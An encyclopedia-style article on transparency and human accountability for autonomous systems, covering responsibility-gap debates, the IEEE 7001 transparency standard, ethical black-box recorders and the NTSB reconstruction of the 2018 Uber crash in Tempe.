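# Transparency and human accountability for autonomous vehicles, weapons and medical devices

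## What transparency and human accountability mean for a machine that acts by itself

Transparency and human accountability are requirements that laws, technical standards and ethical codes place, usually together, on autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that make some decisions themselves. The usual examples are driverless cars, weapons that select targets and software that diagnoses disease. Transparency means that people should be able to find out what the machine did and why, and accountability means that a person or an organisation, never the machine, should answer for its use. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have disagreed about whether anyone can meet the accountability requirement once a machine learns from experience and acts faster than its supervisors can follow.

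### Degrees of autonomy

No sharp line separates autonomous machines from other machines. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, define an autonomous system as one that can operate and decide unsupervised "to a certain extent". Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, adopts a ten-step scale from human factors research, ranging from a computer that gives its user no help to one that makes every decision without human input. The best-known scale for cars, from the engineering standards body SAE International, has six levels.

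| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives, in stated conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives, in stated conditions, and reaches a safe stop without help | Nothing, within those conditions |
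| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The most important change in the levels of driving automation comes between levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. The levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work, not how well the system drives or who pays after a crash. Moving up the scale does, however, make things harder for anyone who must answer for the vehicle. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that autonomy makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, and that prediction matters most in safety-critical work.

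### One accident and six terms

A hypothetical accident helps to distinguish the terms. A hospital uses robot carts to move linen at night. The carts steer themselves and adjust their routes from experience. One supervisor watches twelve of them on a screen and can stop any cart with a button. One night a cart cuts the inside of a corner, which it has learned to do because it saves time, and hits a patient who is using a walking frame, breaking her hip. She was visible in one of the twelve small pictures on the supervisor's screen for about two seconds before the collision.

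Transparency, in the definition that Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, set out for a draft engineering standard, is a transfer of information from a system or its designers to somebody with a stake in it. The information must be honest, must bear on the causes of what the system did, and must come in a form that the recipient can use. A misleading account therefore does not count, however detailed it is. Nor does a file of raw sensor data count if the hospital sends it to the patient, though the same file may be just what an accident investigator wants. (The finished standard, IEEE 7001, grades transparency by who needs it.)

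Explainability is the part of transparency that a non-expert can follow. If the patient's daughter asks why the cart was so close to the wall, "it had found that the short way round was quicker" is an explanation. Traceability is the ability to use records, such as a time-stamped log of sensor readings and motor commands, to reconstruct how the cart came to act as it did. A cart can have either one without the other, for example if only engineers can read its log, or if it gives a fluent reason on the night but keeps no record to check that reason against.

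The remaining terms concern people. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adopts, for public bodies, the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The hospital's director has this relationship with the hospital's board. Moral responsibility here means deserving blame, which traditionally depends on what a person knew and controlled. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty.

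Legal liability, blame and the duty to explain don't always go together. The hospital may owe the patient money under a no-fault rule even if nobody did anything wrong. A manager who ignored the nurses' complaints about corners deserves blame even if her case never reaches court. The director owes the board an explanation in either case.

### Three claims about who answers

People who declare that humans remain accountable for autonomous systems may mean any of three things:

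- No machine can be accountable.
- Whenever a machine does harm, some person or organisation is accountable.
- Whenever a machine does harm, a particular human being who had real control over it is accountable.

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that machines cannot be held morally responsible. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fit object of punishment or reward, and punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way that others find morally compelling. An owner can scrap a machine or restrict its movements, but for the foreseeable future this will not count as punishment. If a hospital scraps an autonomous cart that harmed a patient, she will still want to know who is responsible.

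The cart's inability to answer for what it does does not imply that any human controls it, since it gives the supervisor no more time and the maker no more foresight. Sparrow's position shows that the inference fails. He holds that machines cannot be responsible for what they do, and also that no human can fairly be held responsible for what sufficiently autonomous weapons do. An accountable organisation does not guarantee that any individual was in control either. The hospital can apologise, explain itself and pay even if no one it employs could have stopped the cart in time. The familiar formula from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, that accountability cannot pass to machines, is on its own only a claim about machines.

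The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, sponsored five Principles of Robotics that call for both transparency and human accountability. Bryson, who helped write them, dates them to 2011 in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). Winfield and colleagues call them the first national-level policy on AI. Principle four tells designers not to deceive vulnerable users and adds, of robots, that "their machine nature should be transparent". Principle five reads: "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed."

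In the *Principles of Robotics* (2016), transparency and human accountability are both narrower than they sound. Transparency means that a user knows she is dealing with a manufactured thing, as the patient with the broken hip did. It does not cover what caused a particular act. Principle five requires naming a responsible person, but this can be whoever the law makes responsible, whether or not that person had control. Principle two, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", goes further in spirit, but it also leaves open which humans are responsible and on what grounds.

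### The responsibility gap

Doubts about those grounds are usually called the "responsibility gap", from the title of *The responsibility gap*, in which Matthias (2004) argued that for some machines nobody meets the conditions for blame.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine somebody meets this condition. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so a user who follows it has control and answers for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, its maker answers.
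3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules by which it acts. Neither maker nor user can then predict its particular acts.
4. Supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine works too fast, has information that the supervisor lacks, or operates where no expert is available.
5. For a growing class of acts, therefore, nobody has enough control for blame to be just.

A man who burns down his house with a candle is ordinarily responsible, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is. This rule is hard to apply to machines that learn. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in service, so their errors are part of the method and not defects that a better programmer would have removed. Matthias imagines an adaptive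 lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker built the lift correctly, but it had since altered its own settings to suit the traffic in the building. Human supervision can also be impractical. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, which would be pointless if a pathologist had to check each result. Society could give up such machines, but Matthias thinks that unrealistic, and so the gap in responsibility remains.

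Matthias's premise that nobody could predict the machine's act has held up. Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, and they report a trade-off in which systems built from explicit rules are often easier to verify, while machine learning usually copes better with scale. His inference that nobody is therefore to blame is weaker. He requires control over the specific act, and he dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's performance because it doesn't guarantee against error. Yet people often blame each other for taking a known kind of risk. The cart's maker could foresee that a cart whose software rewards speed would start to cut corners, even if it could not foresee this patient at this corner. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a maker might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warning.

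Sparrow applies the argument to war, using the example of an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have disclosed that it could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns will also make choices they did not intend, and he argues that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order long-range artillery fire, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer is being blamed for a choice he did not make. The machine itself cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow also holds that a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death, as a minimum of respect for the enemy. He concludes that it would be wrong to deploy such weapons, whereas Matthias concluded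 that society must find new rules for machines it will use anyway.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that are "autonomous" in the sense that they act on something like beliefs and goals of their own. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to bear full responsibility. He grants that the weapons that existed when he wrote were more like artillery. A car at SAE level 4 drives without supervision, but we need not assume that it has goals of its own, and reaching that level does not by itself end its makers' responsibility for what it does.

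Sparrow thinks that requiring human approval of every lethal decision would only postpone the difficulty, because combat is getting faster and radio links are an obvious target. A pilot who approves a strike based on a computer's identification of the target is also relying on a decision the computer has already made.

### Four gaps instead of one

Both arguments are about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this focus is too narrow. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, and the hospital could have all four at once.

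A culpability gap exists if everyone involved in the accident has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap exists if the people who work with the carts can no longer explain to the patient, or to each other, why things are done as they are. A public accountability gap exists if the hospital belongs to the state and its officials cannot account for the carts to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and keeps it secret. An active responsibility gap exists if, before the accident, nobody saw it as their job to ask how a time-saving cart would affect slow walkers, or if those who did lacked the skill or the will to act.

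Gaps in accountability existed before learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms to which many people each contributed a little, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Opaque software, trade secrecy and outsourcing add to the difficulty. A remedy for one gap can leave the others unchanged. For example, compensating a patient hurt by an autonomous cart does not make the next cart safer unless somebody has a reason to change it.

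### Replies to the gap

Some argue that the gap is overstated. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technologically feasible and kept it small for each individual. On this view, a few blameless accidents with robots would be no different. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable but think the reply assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge looks like, but nobody has settled what it looks like for a machine whose behaviour depends on its maker, its data and its users together. Leaving the threshold to technical experts also takes a public question away from the public. This objection seems right, but it is an argument for writing better standards of care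 and gives no reason to think them impossible.

Other critics doubt the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls it defective as currently understood and proposes to replace it with two narrower concepts, epistemic gaps and misalignments of control. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment. That would explain why people who agree on how the machines work still disagree about responsibility gaps.

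A different reply is that organisations can fill the gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility over many ranks. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. Such consent does much to weaken Sparrow's complaint that the officer suffers an injustice. It supports the claim that some person or organisation is always accountable, but not the stronger claim about a controlling human, because the person who consents gains no control over the machine. Relying on payment alone also raises practical worries. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a rich company may absorb the cost, and that liability rules do not cover risky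 conduct that happens to cause no provable harm.

The most ambitious reply is to design systems so that the gap doesn't arise. "Meaningful human control" began as a phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a philosophical account in 2018. Their account sets two conditions on the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. Under the tracking condition, the arrangement must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can and cannot do, know that they are a proper target for blame, and be able to live up to that role.

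The hospital fails both. The carts' software should have taken patients' safety into account, but it responded to minutes saved. The engineers understood the learning method but had never seen the ward, while the supervisor knew the ward but didn't know that the carts changed their routes. The hospital might satisfy the account by capping the carts' speed at corners and giving one trained manager the authority to approve what they learn before they use it, and no one would need to steer them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow that an unsupervised driverless car could be under meaningful human control in a dedicated lane with readable signs, whereas today's battlefields are typically too hard for a machine to interpret.

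This turns the claim that a human is in control into a requirement that designers must meet and cannot assume. Its weak point is the word "relevant", because the tracking condition does not rank the reasons of hospital managers who want linen delivered faster against those of patients who want clear corridors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present their own use of the account as a sketch for later work.

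### The moral crumple zone

The gap theorists fear that nobody will take the blame, while Elish fears that the wrong person will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system he or she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. For weeks, managers had put off dealing with a pipe that kept clogging. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles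 Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. The presidential commission found systemic faults, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. She argues that they received too large a share of the blame, which is harder to prove than that the wrong people were blamed. Two well-known accidents, this one and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, show that operators can be blamed disproportionately, but not how often this happens.

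The hospital supervisor, the obvious candidate, had a screen and a stop button, so on paper a human was overseeing the carts. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, draws on recent work holding that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The supervisor had only two seconds and a twelfth of a screen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, would have slowed her further. An organisation that closes its responsibility gap by appointing someone like her has created a crumple zone. The tracing condition therefore depends on a person's actual capacities rather than her job title.

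### Why transparency is necessary and not sufficient

Telling a scapegoat from a culprit takes information. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle, and they hold that accountability is impossible without it. In the hospital case, if the cart kept no log, the board cannot tell whether the cause was a failed sensor, a learned habit or a sleeping supervisor. It then has no way to check the answers it gets, which gives an advantage to whoever tells the most convenient story.

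Santoni de Sio and Mecacci seem to disagree, since they argue that an explainable algorithm is not always necessary. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be to blame for the civilians it kills, even if no one ever works out why it fired. But to blame him, somebody must be able to establish what he knew about the weapon and that he chose to use it. Accountability therefore requires a record of human decisions and of the limits that people knew about, even when it does not require an explanation of the machine's inner workings.

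Suppose the hospital keeps perfect records and publishes them all, including when the sensors detected the patient and on which night the cart began to cut that corner. Experts who reconstruct the accident over several months learn things the supervisor could not have known in two seconds, so the log does not make her blameworthy. It also does not oblige the maker to answer questions or give anyone the power to ask them, so the patient could read the whole log and still no one would have to reply to her. Longo uses the term "transparency fallacy" for explanations that come without a reviewer or a remedy.

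## IEEE 7001: a standard that grades transparency by who needs it

When an autonomous linen cart knocks down a patient, the patient, the cart's supervisor and the accident investigator need to know different things about the cart. IEEE 7001 is a technical standard based on this difference. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body that writes engineering standards, accepted it in December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022. It covers all kinds of autonomous systems, including vehicles, care robots, chatbots and programs that suggest a diagnosis. IEEE (2022) describes it as an "umbrella" from which standards for particular industries might develop. It is free to read.

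The standard grew out of a principle in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a series of IEEE reports on the ethics of autonomous systems, that the basis of a system's decision should always be discoverable. Nobody can test a machine against a principle that general, so the working group, whose draft was numbered P7001, had to replace it with features that an assessor can check are present or absent.

### Why the definition includes the word "honest"

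The draft's definition of transparency requires information to be honest, relevant and usable. It covers information from a system's designers as well as from the system itself, because Winfield and colleagues consider the designers responsible for what people learn about the system.

The people who supply this information often have something to lose from it. Without the word "honest", a maker could satisfy the definition with a clear, relevant but untrue account. Honesty is also the hardest part of the definition to test. An assessor can see at once whether a manual exists, but has to compare it with the machine's behaviour to check its accuracy.

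### Five groups and their scales

The five groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system gets a separate score from 0 to 5 for each group, and a high score for one doesn't imply a high score for another. A system meets a level if it demonstrably has the feature that level describes.

The drafters had to decide whether to describe good current practice or go beyond it. They set level 1 at what a well-designed system already has or could easily add. Higher levels demand more, and some depend on research that was still going on. The scales below are the draft's scales for users and investigators, in the abbreviated version for robots that Winfield and colleagues published.

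| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an existing standard format that also records high-level decisions |
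| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the simulation without the written manual. One of the two question functions explains a single past action when a user asks, "Why did you just do that?" With the other, a user can ask a care robot what it would do if she fell, and so learn to predict its behaviour.

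A level 2 log would show investigators how close to the wall the linen cart turned. A level 3 log would also record that the cart chose the short route, and a level 4 log would add the reason, which was to save time. Level 4 is much harder to build because the recorder needs access to the internal workings of the control software, which makers don't normally open to other devices.

For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers need at least a technical specification and evidence that the maker has checked the system against it and tested whether the system is fit for purpose. Higher levels for certifiers add simulations, source code and details of where the training data came from.

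The lawyers' scale is mostly about the company. It begins with certified quality management and goes on to an ethical risk assessment, an ethical governance process and complete audit trails. This part of the standard comes closest to accountability. The hospital's board could check the risk assessment to find out whether anyone had asked how a time-saving cart would affect slow walkers.

The finished standard keeps the same basic design. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the fifth group as expert advisers in litigation or administrative proceedings, a somewhat wider group than the lawyers and expert witnesses in the draft. It also gives every group five levels, whereas the draft table left the users' fifth level undefined. The table above therefore shows how the scales work, but a company that wants to claim a score should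 use the wording of the finished standard.

### Assessing a system and specifying one

The draft sets out two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment scores a system that already exists, while a System Transparency Specification fixes the scores that a new one must reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the second with an imaginary company, nextVac, which makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. After talking to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, it decides on these levels:

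- Users: 1 and 2, a manual and an interactive online guide. The robot has few behaviours, and lights and sounds indicate them, so it doesn't need to answer questions.
- Public: 1 and 2. The robot is plainly a machine, physical cues show where its sensors are, and the company publishes what data it stores and why.
- Certifiers: 3. They receive a description of the robot, an account of its testing and a simulation.
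- Investigators: 3. The log includes high-level decisions but not the reasons for them, because the robot does little and does not learn.
- Lawyers: 4. The company keeps full audit trails of its quality management, risk assessment and ethical governance.

These levels feed into the design, which then goes through an ethical risk assessment. The company repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks. The exercise may be most useful for making nextVac justify the levels it declines. Its reason for stopping at level 3 for investigators would not work for the linen carts, because they learn.

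### Scoring a driverless shuttle

As an example, a hypothetical shuttle that carries passengers between a railway station and a business park with no driver on board would be scored as follows on the draft's scales.

| Group | Score | Evidence | Why it scores no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 3 | A passenger guide covers stops, obstacles and emergencies. A button by the door gives a spoken reason for the last manoeuvre. | It cannot answer "what would you do if…?" |
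| Public | 1 | Signs on all sides and a recorded announcement identify it as driverless. | Nothing tells pedestrians that its cameras record them. |
| Certifiers | 2 | The maker supplies a description of the system and an account of how it validated it. | It provides no simulation. |
| Investigators | 2 | Cameras record the scene, and a time-stamped log holds sensor inputs, commands, motor outputs, decisions and reasons. | The log is in the maker's own format. |
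| Lawyers | 1 | The maker has certified quality management. | It has done no ethical risk assessment. |

The users' score skips level 2, which the draft allows. Before granting level 3, an assessor should compare a sample of the spoken reasons with the log. If pressing the button always gives "traffic ahead" as the reason for braking, even when the shuttle brakes for a plastic bag, the information is not honest.

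The shuttle scores only 2 for investigators, even though its log already holds the reasons that level 4 requires, because level 3 requires a standard format and the levels are cumulative. If the maker adopted a standard format, the score would rise to 4 without the shuttle recording anything new. The lawyers' score is more worrying because it means that the company has no documented assessment of whom the shuttle might harm. An average of the five scores would obscure this. None of the scores measures how safely the shuttle drives.

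### The ethical black box

The investigators' scale depends on an event data recorder, a device that stores time-stamped inputs, commands and actions. It is modelled on the aircraft flight recorder, which larger aircraft began to carry in 1958 and now stores more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. Cars have had simpler recorders for years. The IEEE Standards Association complains that the recorders in early driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

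Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed an equivalent for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). The device would continuously record what a robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state. They call it "ethical" because they think putting robots among people without one is irresponsible. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield argues that the law should require a standard recorder in every robot and in some AI systems. Rules for automated vehicles already require some recording, as a later section explains.

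*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a first specification for a data recorder in robots that deal directly with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so leaving a robot running after an accident may erase the evidence.

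The specification makes little compulsory. Every recorder must hold the name and contact details of a responsible person, in line with the fifth EPSRC principle. But in the operational records, everything except housekeeping entries such as the time is optional, including the robot's decisions and its reasons for them. A recorder could therefore meet the specification without recording enough for the robot to reach level 3 for investigators.

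### Mock accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the idea by staging accidents and asking investigators who did not know the script to explain them. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot in April 2022. A volunteer pretended to be injured on the floor of a mock flat while a care robot wandered about instead of calling for help. Two investigators examined the robot, read its log and questioned witnesses, who were not always reliable, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS reports similar success in a full version in July 2022 and in a 2023 investigation of a toy robot dog whose behaviour a software virus had changed.

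The most informative trial took place in February 2024, when Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged a warehouse accident involving a powered suit that helps its wearer lift (*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, 2024). "Paul", who is wearing the suit, scuffles with his co-worker "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting without a supervisor. A box falls on Paul's face, and he says the suit stopped responding. His manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

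In the second accident, the log showed every reading dropping to zero as Paul fell. From this the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power, as the organisers had secretly arranged. Without the log, it would have been Paul's word against a manager's plausible story about an upset worker. This is a small example of a record protecting someone from becoming a moral crumple zone.

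The scuffle was harder to explain. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. But a real and unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors, so the investigators had little confidence in that inference.

They also found the data hard to read and wanted a tool to plot or replay them, as level 5 requires. A row of zeros could in principle mean that either the robot or the recorder had stopped working, so the team recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working. The investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. They also warned that a log can be persuasive but misleading, because it records only part of what happened.

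These trials show that investigators can use such a recorder, but not how much it helps, because the published accounts describe no second team investigating the same accident without the log. There were also only a few trials, and the recorder's inventors ran them.

Another difficulty is deciding what the log may be used for. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that in aviation, evidence from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This encourages staff to speak openly. Yet Winfield and Jirotka also want the black box to help establish responsibility, and in IEEE 7001 the lawyers rely on the investigators' findings. A hospital that fits recorders to its carts should decide before an accident who may use the log against whom.

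### Privacy and security

A useful accident record also contains information about the people nearby. The draft recorder specification has fields for camera images and sound clips. Explanations can also expose private information, since a toy that explains its behaviour to a visitor may reveal something about the child who owns it. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues already treated the privacy of such data as an open question.

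The nextVac example doesn't resolve this. The company promises that its log will hold no personal data, but it also wants level 3 for investigators, which includes the level 1 requirement to capture the robot's surroundings. In a hospital corridor, those include patients. The robot could perhaps record distances and outlines instead of video, but investigators would then learn less about who was there and what they were doing.

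Security can also conflict with transparency, since secrecy about how a system works is often its first line of defence. Giving different people different information removes part of the conflict. A maker can tell the public that it encrypts patient data without publishing the keys, and investigators can see a log that bystanders cannot. But someone still has to decide who gets access. Winfield and colleagues leave the appropriate level of transparency to an ethical risk assessment, which the maker may well carry out itself.

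### What compliance is worth

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, and the minimum for compliance is low. In the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with only an adequate user manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues accept that this might be enough for some harmless uses, but they consider it misleading to state only that a system complies. They want makers to give the scores for all five groups, and buyers should insist on this too.

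The standard also does not tell designers how to build the features. For some of the higher levels, suitable methods did not exist when the working group wrote the draft. Artificial neural networks are a particular problem because nobody can read them as a list of rules. Other documents have begun to offer guidance. IEEE approved a guide to methods of explainable AI in February 2024, and ISO/IEC (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, sets out what explanations should aim to do for each type of stakeholder and at each stage of a system's life.

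Explanations can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, and they worry that this contributes to automation bias. The shuttle's talking button might reassure passengers even if the shuttle drives badly. A later section covers experiments on this.

### Adoption, and newer ideas about records

Winfield and colleagues proposed judging the standard's success by whether people applied it to real systems and whether narrower standards for particular industries followed. By late 2026 there was little public evidence of either. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey, both cite the standard, which shows that researchers know about it but not that manufacturers use it. IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, also covers transparency, but its criteria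 date from 2019, before the standard existed, so a certificate does not prove a score on the 7001 scales.

Researchers at the European Commission's research centre compared the October 2021 draft of IEEE 7001 with the proposed EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023, *AI Watch*). They found the draft valuable on record-keeping and human oversight, especially its guidance on logging decisions and internal events. They recommended that European standards bodies borrow from it, but thought its highest levels were too experimental to use. Companies have less legal incentive to follow IEEE 7001 than a harmonised European standard, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. IEEE is not one of the bodies that write harmonised standards.

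The AI Act's logging rule has prompted new proposals about what a record should contain. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, published in September 2026, describes a system called TRACE that ties each decision to the sensor inputs behind it. According to the paper, outside reviewers could then check decisions against a safety specification without seeing the maker's software model or training data. This would ease the conflict with trade secrecy.

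*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses a weakness that the published IEEE levels do not mention. When an accident involves several machines and companies, each company has a reason to dispute the log, and ordinary logs cannot prove who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in or whether any are missing. The draft for the ethical black box has this weakness because its simple checksum would catch accidental damage but not a forger who recalculated it. In Audita, every machine or person signs each command cryptographically and cites the earlier messages that prompted it. The system seals the messages in batches so that later changes can be detected.

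Audita also calculates degrees of responsibility. It looks for the smallest set of messages, *X*, that would have had to change to prevent the harm. If necessary, it holds another set, *W*, as it actually was. The degree is 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|), where |*X*| and |*W*| are the sizes of the two sets. If one command sent a cart into an occupied corridor, its sender scores 1. If two controllers each sent a command that was enough on its own to cause the harm, both commands must change to prevent it, and each sender scores ½. A missing command, such as a supervisor's failure to order a stop, can also count as a cause.

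Under Audita, a sender with a high degree is at fault only if it also broke a duty recorded in advance. In tests on teams of language models solving mathematics problems, Du and Chen's method assigned responsibility with about a third of the error of a standard method. Its guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key and that all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel. For example, the channel would not record a manager telling the supervisor in the corridor to stop pressing the button so often.

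## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: the safety driver is convicted

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person to die in a crash with a self-driving test car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez over the death.

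The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber meant the system to reach SAE level 4 eventually, but during testing Vasquez had to watch the road constantly, like the driver of a level 2 car.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table combines the car's log with video from a camera facing Vasquez.

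| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classes her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Classes her as "other" (an unknown object), standing still | |
| 4.2 | Classes her as a vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Keeps "vehicle" and predicts that she will travel along the next lane | |
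| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | Keeps "bicycle" and predicts that she will travel along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer round her, and begins a one-second pause in braking | |
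| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where Herzberg would go. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving sideways across the road. It then based its prediction on how objects of the new class usually move. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

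Uber deliberately built the pause in braking into its software. It told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking to build up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. The car didn't alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently.

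Earlier recognition, in the four seconds before the pause, would probably have helped far more than removing the pause. Under Uber's limits, braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the pause began. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that even without the pause, the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. When Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

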